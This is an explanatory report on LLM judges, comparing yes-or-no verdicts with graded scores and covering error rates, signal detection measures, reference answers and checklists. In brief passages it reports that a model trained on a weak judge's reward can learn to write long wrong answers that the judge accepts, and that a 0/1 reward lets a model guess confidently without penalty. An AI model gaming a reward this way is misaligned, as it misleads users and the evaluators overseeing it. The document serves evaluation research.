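# True/false verdicts and graded scores from LLM judges: what each measures and how each fails

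## What an LLM judge is asked and what it returns

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate a text, usually an answer written by another language model. Depending on the prompt, the judge returns a yes-or-no verdict, such as correct or incorrect; a graded score, such as 4 out of 5; or a preference between two answers. Researchers use judges to mark models' answers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers use them to choose training examples and sometimes to provide the reward during training. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect the trained model as well as benchmark scores. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of what models pick up from a judge during training, found that some judges rejected correct answers about states that no longer exist.

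People use LLM judges mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how similar a text is to a reference text, so they help little with open-ended questions that have no reference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named two advantages of a judge: it scales, and it can give a rationale with its score. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

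An early LLM judge came with *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The judge, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on human labels, predicted with 90 to 96% accuracy on validation data whether people would call an answer truthful. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 either rated each answer from 1 to 10 or chose between two. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries and dialogue on qualities such as coherence. These two works did much to make scores and preferences common. Benchmarks of factual question answering kept using correct/incorrect graders. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and a ChatGPT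 grader labels every response correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) still grades SimpleQA answers this way, with a prompt that allows only the letters A, B or C as output.

### The prompt

A judge's prompt normally contains the question, the answer or answers, some criteria, and an instruction about the form of the output. The criteria can be a simple list or detailed guidance. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for scoring one answer lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without defining them. Liu and colleagues defined each quality separately, with a paragraph on coherence, and had the model write evaluation steps, which they added to the prompt.

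The prompt may also include a reference answer, which is known to be correct, as *No Free Labels* (2025) notes in describing the usual set-up. A reference answer changes the judge's input but doesn't determine its output format, and Zheng and colleagues wrote reference-guided prompts for both scores and preferences. It is therefore a little misleading to list "reference-guided" judging as a third kind alongside scoring and comparison, as guides often do, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

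What the reference does change is the work. Without one, the judge has to know the fact or solve the problem. With one, it has to decide whether two answers match. Zheng and colleagues saw the difference in a very small test in 2023, with ten mathematics questions and each pair of answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt and in 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately, without seeing the candidates, and its solution then went into the prompt as the reference. (That reference was the model's own work, so it could itself have been wrong.)

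### Format and property

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) divides judge outputs more finely. It separates ordered ratings, such as 1 to 5, from continuous scores, and adds a scale on which the judge may abstain if it lacks the information to decide. This report counts both ordered ratings and continuous scores as graded scores. An abstention means that the judge could not assess the answer, unlike SimpleQA's "not attempted", which means that the answer made no real attempt at the question.

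All of these are distinctions of *format*, the shape of the output. The *property* is what the prompt asks about, and four properties recur in this literature:

- truth, or whether the answer is correct;
- plausibility, or how likely the answer seems given what the rater knows;
- overall quality, usually a blend of correctness, helpfulness, clarity and so on;
- relative merit, or which of two answers is better in some stated respect.

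An LLM judge can give either a verdict or a score, whether it is asked about truth or quality. The software package UQLM (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) has four templates for asking whether a response is correct, each with a different set of permitted answers: correct or incorrect; correct, uncertain or incorrect; any number from 0 to 1; and a five-point scale. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) also varied the answer format, but for a question about quality. Its judges received one set of criteria (helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity) and had to return either ACCEPT or REJECT, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100, with only the final instruction changed. A parallel prompt asked for comparisons. The VERDICT software library (Kalra and Tang, 2025) separates the question from the answer format in its code, so the user writes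 the prompt in one place and sets the permitted scale in another.

A study that changes both the property being judged and the response format at once can't show which one caused a difference in reliability. Suppose one judge marks answers correct or incorrect, a second rates their quality from 1 to 10, and the second is less reliable. The scale may be at fault, or quality may be harder to judge than truth. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, which used ten recent reasoning models as judges, contains both a clean comparison and a confounded one. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four numerical scales. The property stayed fixed within each task, so a shift in the ratings between scales is an effect of the scale. The same models also marked answers to difficult exam questions correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view. These verdicts differ from the ratings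 in property, format, material and use of a reference, so a difference in reliability between the two has at least four possible causes.

### One question in eight prompts

A single example can show the formats and properties side by side. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are two answers to judge. The first is one word, "Canberra". The second is a short paragraph:

> The capital of Australia is Sydney. It is the country's best-known city and main financial centre, it hosted the 2000 Olympic Games, and the Prime Minister has an official residence on its harbour, Kirribilli House.

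Everything in the paragraph after its first sentence is true. The first sentence is false.

Each prompt opens in the same way:

> You will see a question and an answer to it.
>
> Question: What is the capital of Australia?
>
> Answer: (the answer to be judged)

For a comparison, the opening contains both answers, with "Canberra" as A and the paragraph as B. Otherwise, only the last instruction varies. The outputs in the table illustrate what an ideal judge would return if it had the facts and followed the instruction exactly, and no model produced them.

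| Property and format | Last instruction | "Canberra" | Sydney paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, verdict | Is the answer correct? Return YES or NO. | YES | NO |
| Truth, graded score | How likely is the answer to be correct? Return a number from 0 to 100. | 100 | 0 |
| Plausibility, verdict | Could a reader who knows little about Australia believe this answer? Return YES or NO. | YES | YES |
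| Plausibility, graded score | How likely would this answer seem to such a reader? Return a number from 0 to 100. | 40 | 85 |
| Quality, verdict | Considering correctness, completeness and clarity, is the answer good enough to use? Return ACCEPT or REJECT. | ACCEPT | REJECT |
| Quality, graded score | Considering the same criteria, rate the answer from 1 to 5. | 4 | 2 |
| Relative merit (accuracy), preference | Which answer is more accurate? Return A, B or TIE. | wins | loses |
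| Relative merit (argument), preference | Which answer is more detailed and better argued? Return A, B or TIE. | loses | wins |

The plausibility scores correctly rank the false answer far above the true one, because a reader who has heard of Sydney but never of Canberra would find the false answer convincing. The prompt has to specify that reader, though. If the judge were asked only how plausible each answer is, an ideal judge would use its own knowledge and score the true answer close to 100 and the false one close to 0, so the scores would measure truth again.

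The quality scores of 4 and 2 are the least firmly determined numbers in the table. The instruction lists three criteria without specifying how much a false claim should lower the score, so a judge that returned 5 and 1 would be following it equally well. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness in their own work, which combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure of helpfulness.

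In the last row, the winning answer is wrong. It won because the criteria were detail and argument, and the paragraph has more of both. Changing the criterion to accuracy fixes that case, but preference judgments can still favor a false answer. If the judge has to choose between the Sydney paragraph and the one-word answer "Melbourne", with no ties allowed, a false answer will win because both are false.

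Adding a reference answer to the first row would not change its ideal outputs. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026), a study of question answering in Cantonese, Bavarian and other varieties, uses a prompt of this kind, which gives the judge the correct answer and requires a one-word reply of YES or NO. With "Reference answer: Canberra" in the prompt, the judge doesn't need to know any geography, but it still needs a rule for partial matches. Under SimpleQA's definitions, "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" is correct because it contains the reference and contradicts nothing in it. "Canberra, and I think Sydney too" is incorrect because it contradicts the reference, even though the contradiction is hedged.

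### From text to label

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. After a judge processes the truth prompt containing the Sydney paragraph, those probabilities might be 0.80 for NO, 0.18 for YES and 0.02 for everything else (these figures are also invented). Software then turns the probabilities into a label in one of two ways. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so this judge returns NO every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same judge with the same prompt returns YES on roughly one run in six.

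Either way, the published label is only YES or NO, without the probabilities behind it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, observe that most earlier work used only the text that judges produce. With the probabilities, a researcher can also average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, or adjust the judge's decision criterion, which is the amount of apparent support it needs before it returns YES. Some providers do not release the probabilities. Liu and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4 in 2023 and estimated them by sampling each rating 20 times.

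Many prompts require a rationale before the label, so the label's probabilities depend on what the judge has just written. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on judges that scored single answers from 1 to 9. They used RewardBench, a set of human-labelled answer pairs. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. They attribute the drop to the model following one line of reasoning, which removes its initial uncertainty. A label probability near 1 after a rationale is therefore weaker evidence of certainty than it appears.

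A program then has to extract the label from the judge's output. In one set of comparisons by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 broke the required output format up to 3.8% of the time. This problem has nearly disappeared for simple labels. In Gondara and colleagues' 2026 study, the program could read at least 99.8% of outputs for every judge and format.

### Sensitivity and specificity

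A judge that returns verdicts can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. Counting both kinds of error requires answers whose true status is known, usually from human labels, and a two-by-two table. The counts below apply the example error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) to 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
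|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 90 | 10 |
| Answer is incorrect | 30 | 70 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 90/100 or 0.9. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 70/100 or 0.7. The judge accepts 120 of the 200 answers, so using the share marked correct as the model's accuracy would give 60%, when the true accuracy is 50%. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluations publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

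The judge's own accuracy can't replace sensitivity and specificity, because it doesn't show whether the errors are wrong rejections or wrong acceptances. It is 160/200, or 80%, and it would still be 80% if the judge rejected 30 correct answers and accepted 10 incorrect ones. Rao and Callison-Burch show that several popular agreement statistics have the same limitation. At the extreme, a judge that accepts every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

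In a 2024 quality check of SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a human trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the ChatGPT grader rejected 56 of the answers. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were correct. If every answer the grader accepted was also correct, which they assumed and did not check, then 959 answers were correct and the grader accepted 944 of them, a sensitivity of 98.4%. Yet more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes. That share is high because the trainer gave few wrong answers, so 15 false rejections made up a large part of the total. Specificity can't be calculated from this check, because nobody looked for wrong answers among the 944.

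Graded scores have no sensitivity or specificity until someone picks a cut-off, such as counting 4 and above as acceptance, and each cut-off gives a different pair of values. A cut-off can't be applied to a preference, because a preference ranks two answers without classifying either as correct.

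## Yes-or-no verdicts on factual correctness

A judge can check an answer's correctness with or without a reference answer. Without one, it relies on what it learned in training or on evidence in the prompt, such as a document or an image.

### Grading against a reference answer

The table below gives the SimpleQA grader's rules for its three outcomes. The example replies come from the grader's prompt, which *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full. The question is "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?" and the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha".

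| Outcome | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and contradicts nothing in it | "sasha and malia obama" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan." |
| Not attempted | Leaves out some or all of the reference answer but contradicts nothing in it | "I don't know." |

Much of the prompt is rules for borderline cases. The grader must ignore capitalization, word order and misspelt names. A reply may omit anything the question already implies. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

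Other graders use the same labels with different rules. The prompt in *Cortex* counts incomplete answers as "incorrect". Suppose a question asks for a month and year and the reply gives only the right year. That reply is "not attempted" under Wei and colleagues' definitions, because it contradicts nothing, but "incorrect" under those in *Cortex*. The original prompt is itself a little inconsistent, since it lists the bare reply "Malia" as "incorrect".

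Counting unattempted questions separately from incorrect answers can change how models compare. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude left 35.0% of the questions unattempted, against 1.0% for GPT-4o, and it was right on 44.5% of those it attempted, against less than 39% for GPT-4o.

Wei and colleagues checked by hand 100 replies from each of the grader's three outcomes and disagreed with it on two of the 300. That is a good result, but short replies to questions with a single answer are the easiest kind to grade. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts on such questions as a training reward. They warn that weaker judges may mark very long wrong replies as correct, and that the model being trained can then learn to write them, but they give no error rates.

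A judge may also fail to use the reference it receives. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested this with 13 judges by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with an unrelated person. They then wrote one reply that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, and had the judges grade both against each reference. They told the judges to grade by the reference provided, so a reply naming Lehmann should pass when the reference is Lehmann.

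Many judges failed this test. On science questions with unrelated replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. In most of its errors, it rejected a reply that matched the new reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges understood the task but relied on their own knowledge over the reference. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem.

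Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable models, but in their own tests GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. The failure therefore looks most serious for older or cheaper judges, particularly when a benchmark's answers are out of date or deliberately counterfactual.

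A judge that follows the reference answer will also reject correct replies when that reference is wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had some fault, such as ambiguous wording or sources that disagree.

### Verdicts without a reference

A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept an error it shares. If it had wrongly learned that Sydney was the capital of Australia, it would pass the Sydney paragraph from the earlier example. An LLM judge inherits the judge model's tendency to produce falsehoods, as Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan*, a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models.

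A judge given evidence in the prompt depends less on memory, but it still has to interpret that evidence. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with an answer by GPT-5.4 mini. Of these answers, 84 were correct. The judges saw the picture but no reference answer. When the answers came without explanations, the judges on average accepted more than half of the wrong ones, rejecting 42.4% of them and 23.3% of the correct ones. The questions were hard for the judges, which averaged 52.1% correct when they had to answer them themselves.

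In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) measured what happens when a judge's written evidence is incomplete. Four judges looked for answers that cited an internet standard a newer one had already replaced. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, although a simple lookup program would have caught them all.

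The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those outdated documents as still in force. This affected 24 of the citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of them from the texts alone, but only 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models recovered most of the catches they had lost. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

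Lee and colleagues' judges ignored the reference, whereas Shah and colleagues' judges relied on the record over the documents. Newer models may give supplied material more weight, which would explain both this difference and GPT-5's good result with swapped references, but the tasks are too different to establish that. Still, anyone who gives a judge a database to check against should test the judge on cases missing from the database.

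### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. One method is to split the answer into small claims, find evidence for each, and have a judge decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The answer's score is the share of claims that are supported. Cherif describes FActScore, a benchmark of this kind based mainly on biographies, and notes that such checks depend on how well the software splits the claims and retrieves the evidence.

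The Sydney paragraph makes five claims, and only the one about the capital is false, so it scores 80% even though it gets the question wrong. Splitting the claim about the Prime Minister's residence into two, one about the house and one about its name, would raise the score to 83% without changing the text. An evaluator can avoid passing such an answer by adding a separate verdict on whether it answers the question correctly, or by requiring every claim to be true.

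### The threshold behind a verdict

Every verdict depends on the judge's decision criterion, the threshold of apparent support a claim must meet to get a yes. Two judges that assess evidence equally well can return different verdicts because one has a higher threshold.

Signal detection theory treats a judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones separately from its readiness to accept an answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, traces the theory to a 1966 work by Green and colleagues. Applied to a judge, the theory assumes that each answer produces some amount of apparent support. The amounts for wrong answers and for correct answers form two bell curves of equal width, and correct answers have more support on average. The judge accepts every answer whose apparent support is above its threshold.

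Cai and colleagues calculate the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold from two rates. The correct rejection rate, CRR, is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (its specificity). The incorrect rejection rate, IRR, is the share of correct answers that it rejects (one minus its sensitivity). The formulas are:

> d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)
>
> c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z(p) is the standard normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. Half of the area lies below 0, so z(0.5) = 0, and about 84% lies below 1, so z(0.84) is about 1.

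The formulas follow from the picture. If zero is halfway between the two curves and distance is measured in standard deviations, the curve for wrong answers is centred at −d′/2 and the curve for correct answers at +d′/2. The threshold, at c, is c + d′/2 above the centre for wrong answers, so z(CRR) = c + d′/2. It is c − d′/2 above the centre for correct answers, so z(IRR) = c − d′/2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and averaging them gives c.

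A larger d′ means better discriminability. A positive c means that the judge is strict, and a negative c that it is lenient. (*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses "sensitivity" for d′, which is different from the sensitivity defined earlier.)

The judge in the earlier two-by-two table rejected 70 of 100 wrong answers and 10 of 100 correct ones. Its d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81, and its c is about −0.38. A stricter judge that rejects 90 of the wrong answers and 30 of the correct ones has the same d′, but its c is +0.38. Half of the 200 answers are correct, but the lenient judge passes 60% of the 200 and the strict one 40%. If the strict judge raised its threshold further, to c = 1.2, it would pass only about 20%, with the same d′.

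Real judges also differ in this way. The table uses the rejection rates Cai and colleagues measured in 2026 for answers without explanations. The last three columns are calculated from those rates.

| Judge | CRR | IRR | d′ | c | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 9.5% | 1.60 | −0.51 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 22.6% | 0.17 | −0.67 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 36% |

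GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-VL-2B have almost the same d′, and with only 180 answers neither value is clearly above zero. Yet one passed about twice as many answers as the other. Someone using these verdicts to estimate GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy would get 74% from one judge and 36% from the other, when the true figure was 47%. Qwen also rejected more wrong answers than Gemini did, which looks like an advantage until one sees how many correct answers it rejected. (Explanations attached to the answers lowered c for most of the 14 judges.)

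Calculating d′ and c requires answers already known to be correct or incorrect. Without such answers, a gap between two judges is hard to interpret. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, used judges to decide whether the papers that AI agents cited supported the agents' claims. One judge found that 15.9% of the working citations led to a paper that did not support the claim, while a judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%. The first judge may have been stricter or better at spotting bad citations, and the two percentages are not enough to determine which.

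The formulas also depend on the assumption of equal widths. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) discusses a version in which the curves have different widths, and s is the width of the curve for wrong answers divided by that of the curve for correct ones. In terms of rejection rates, its measure of discriminability is:

> dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(CRR) − s·z(IRR)]

This equals d′ when s = 1. Otherwise, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the judge separates the answers as well as before. Estimating s requires data beyond yes-or-no verdicts, such as confidence ratings, where each level acts as another threshold. d′ also can't be calculated without an adjustment when a rate is at an extreme. For example, if a judge accepts every correct answer, IRR is 0 and z(IRR) is minus infinity.

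### Errors in both directions

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still clearly favor one verdict. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with official answers from the National Fire Agency as references. GPT-4o wrote and judged the replies, and two of the researchers also rated them by hand. The entries are percentages of all the replies.

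| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the replies. It rejected 10.8 of the 72.0 percentage points that people considered correct, for an IRR of 15%, and accepted only 0.9 of the 28.0 points that they considered incorrect, for a CRR of about 97%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.4, so the judge distinguished correct from incorrect replies well but was strict. Its verdicts put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, about ten points lower than the human ratings did. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct an accuracy estimate like this one.

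Some of the strictness may come from the prompt, which required the judge to return 1 only if the reply was both factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official answer. Chae and colleagues say that the judge sometimes rejected correct replies for being underspecified, and elsewhere that most wrong rejections involved replies that added detail to short official answers. Both would make the judge look strict about facts when it was reacting to the amount of detail. Wrongly accepted replies were often generic and left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

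Asgari, Ying and colleagues (*Rubrics Carry the Standard*, October 2026) produced much larger errors in both directions by changing only the criteria. They created 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with known security problems and wrote 24 correct security reports and 48 with one flaw each, such as a missed or invented problem. Three Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) judged the reports against the full list of problems.

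Without any criteria, all three judges passed every correct report. Sonnet also passed 100% of the reports that missed a problem, Haiku passed 83.3% and Opus passed 75.0%. The judges had the list that would have exposed the omissions, but the prompt had no instruction to check for completeness.

The researchers then had Opus write 12 yes-or-no checks for each environment, and a report had to meet all of them to pass. With Sonnet as judge, these checks caught every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Six checks that a researcher wrote for each environment also caught every flawed report, but passed 95.8% of the correct ones.

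Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. With another of the model-written checklists, the judge passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52%, barely better than chance, on a balanced set. Test sets for judges often consist mostly of planted errors, so their accuracy figures could be misleadingly high in the same way.

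### Checklists as combined verdicts

The checks in that experiment form a checklist, a set of separate verdicts that software combines into one result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys rubrics, which are sets of grading criteria. It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately. It calls rubrics "atomic" when each criterion needs only a yes or no, and includes HealthBench among them.

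HealthBench tests models' replies in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as a correct fact or advice to seek urgent care, and carries a positive or negative number of points. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The points let a serious mistake count for more than a small omission, which isn't possible with an unweighted list of verdicts.

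OpenBioRQ uses a similar method for questions that have no known answer. For each question, a model writes five to eight criteria and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3. Every judge then applies the same criteria to every reply. For example, a reply about whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease must acknowledge that no such therapy has entered a trial for the disease, and must not claim that one is proven. The judge gives each criterion a value v of 1 if the reply meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weighted average, Σwv / Σw. If a reply fully met criteria with weights 2 and 3 and partly met another with weight 3, it would score (2 + 3 + 1.5)/8, or 0.81.

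Jeong first had judges score replies on a few broad qualities, and the judges ranked the replies quite differently. With the fixed checklists, the Spearman correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. This is a large gain in consistency, but Jeong compared language models only with one another, not with human experts. Judges can also agree on a bad standard. Asgari's three judges agreed closely on the 12 model-written checks, and each judge marked almost every correct report as failing.

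Breaking a judgement into parts can also lower agreement with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used InfoBench, a dataset for testing how well models follow instructions. Experts had rated each reply overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about parts of the instruction. The researchers used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, to compare each kind of human label with the same kind of judgement by two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

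For GPT-4o, τ was 0.536 for the overall rating and 0.464 when the judge answered each yes-or-no question in a separate call. When it answered all the questions in one call, τ fell to 0.167, and the answers leaned heavily towards yes. Llama's results were similar, with τ at 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166 respectively. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the questions together, which an evaluator can avoid by making more calls.

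The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the overall ratings and the yes-or-no answers were compared with different human labels. Those two sets of labels had a τ of only 0.534 with each other, so even for people, the share of requirements met is a rather different measure from overall quality. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is partly because a simple share gives every requirement the same weight. Their results on student essays, where the separate qualities had graded scores, were also mixed. With GPT-4o, the scores for most qualities agreed with human scores better than the overall score did on one essay task, and worse on two others.

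The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts. If a reply must meet ten criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of correct replies on each, only about 60% of correct replies will pass all ten (0.95^10, if the errors are independent), even though no single check would look faulty. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed check instead of none, one model-written checklist passed 69.4% of correct reports, up from 5.6%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends publishing wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each line of a checklist as well as for the whole checklist, so that users can see which lines to rewrite.

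### The format or the criteria

When a checklist makes judges more consistent, the cause could be the yes-or-no format or the explicit criteria. Jeong's comparison doesn't show which, because it changed the scale and replaced broad qualities with specific criteria at the same time. The new criteria also allowed partial credit, so the final format was not strictly yes or no. Jeong attributes the gain to fixing the criteria in advance, so that every judge evaluates the same things.

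Asgari and colleagues tested the effect of format separately by giving Sonnet the same criteria in three forms: a yes-or-no checklist, a paragraph asking for one overall verdict, and a set of 1-to-5 ratings in which each criterion needed at least a 4. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed in each form.

| Criteria | Checklist | Paragraph | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
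| Six written by a researcher | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

All six combinations caught every flawed report. Replacing the criteria changed the pass rate for correct reports by about 90 percentage points, while changing the format moved it by about four at most. Changing the judge also made little difference. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus passed 95.8 to 100% of correct reports with the researcher's checklist and 0 to 4.2% with the model's checklist.

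The judges did differ when they used a general 1-to-5 scale for qualities such as completeness, with only a 5 counting as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Without specific criteria, the pass rate depended on how readily each model gave a 5.

The format mattered more on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked whether answers and summaries are faithful to their sources. Given ten general criteria, the judge passed 41.2% of the faithful responses when the criteria were written as a checklist and 75.0% when they were written as a paragraph. One criterion forbade conclusions that went beyond the source, and many good responses contained a mild inference of that kind. One such inference failed a response on the checklist, but the judge could treat it as minor when it read the criteria together. Both formats used the same criteria, so the researchers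 attribute the gap to the rule for combining them into a verdict.

The checklist made Sonnet stricter, but also worse at telling faithful responses from unfaithful ones. With no criteria, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones, for a d′ of about 2.0. With the ten-item checklist it caught 95.0%, but d′ fell to about 1.4. A stricter threshold alone would have left d′ unchanged. The estimate comes from only 160 responses and assumes that the distributions for faithful and unfaithful responses have equal widths, but it suggests that some of the criteria measured something other than faithfulness.

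This evidence suggests that a checklist's benefits are more likely to come from its explicit criteria than from its format, and that bad criteria can do more harm than having none. However, the experiment covered only one model family and measured pass rates. Nobody has yet repeated Jeong's comparison of judges while keeping the criteria fixed and changing only the format.

Better criteria seem to require human labels. When Opus revised a model-written checklist after seeing 36 labelled reports, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%, and the checklist still caught every flaw it had caught before. In one run without labels, four rounds of Opus's edits to the researcher's checklist cut that share from 97.2% to 5.6%, mainly by adding requirements for advice on fixing the problems.

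### What a single verdict leaves out

A single verdict doesn't record how serious an error is. In the security experiment, a report that exaggerated the impact of a real problem got the same failing verdict as one that invented a problem, although the second could send an engineer looking for something that doesn't exist. Weights like HealthBench's restore some of that information, but only for errors that the criteria cover.

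Yes-or-no verdicts also hide partial correctness. A reply that names one of two children and a reply that names neither can both be marked incorrect. The loss is greater when the verdict is used as a training reward. Mao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else, so admitting ignorance received the same reward as a confident falsehood. Under that rule, a model that doesn't know the answer can guess without lowering its reward.

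A verdict also doesn't show how confident the judge was. Cai and colleagues had their judges choose among four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", then reduced these to accept or reject. On average the judges called 26.9% of the wrong answers definitely incorrect and another 15.5% probably incorrect. Both groups count equally in the 42.4% rejection rate, although someone choosing which verdicts to check by hand would start with the "probably incorrect" ones. Some judges may abstain when they can't decide, which records the strongest doubts but not how confidence varies among the remaining verdicts.

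## Numerical scores for quality and plausibility

A graded score can keep some of the information that a verdict discards. A judge could give a 3 to the security report that exaggerated a real problem and a 1 to the report that invented one. But a single score requires the judge to weigh an answer's strengths and weaknesses against each other, and the prompt rarely specifies how.

Gondara and colleagues use a typical prompt for ratings from 1 to 5. It lists four criteria, including helpfulness and clarity, but the model returns only one score. The model doesn't score each criterion separately and add up the results, so any weights are implicit and may change from one answer to the next.

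The weight given to each criterion can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose a judge gives one answer 5 for correctness, 2 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and another answer 3, 5 and 4. With equal weights, both average 4. If correctness counts double, the first answer leads by 4.25 to 3.75. If completeness counts double, the second leads by 4.25 to 3.5. Someone who sees only the final scores can't tell which weights the judge used.

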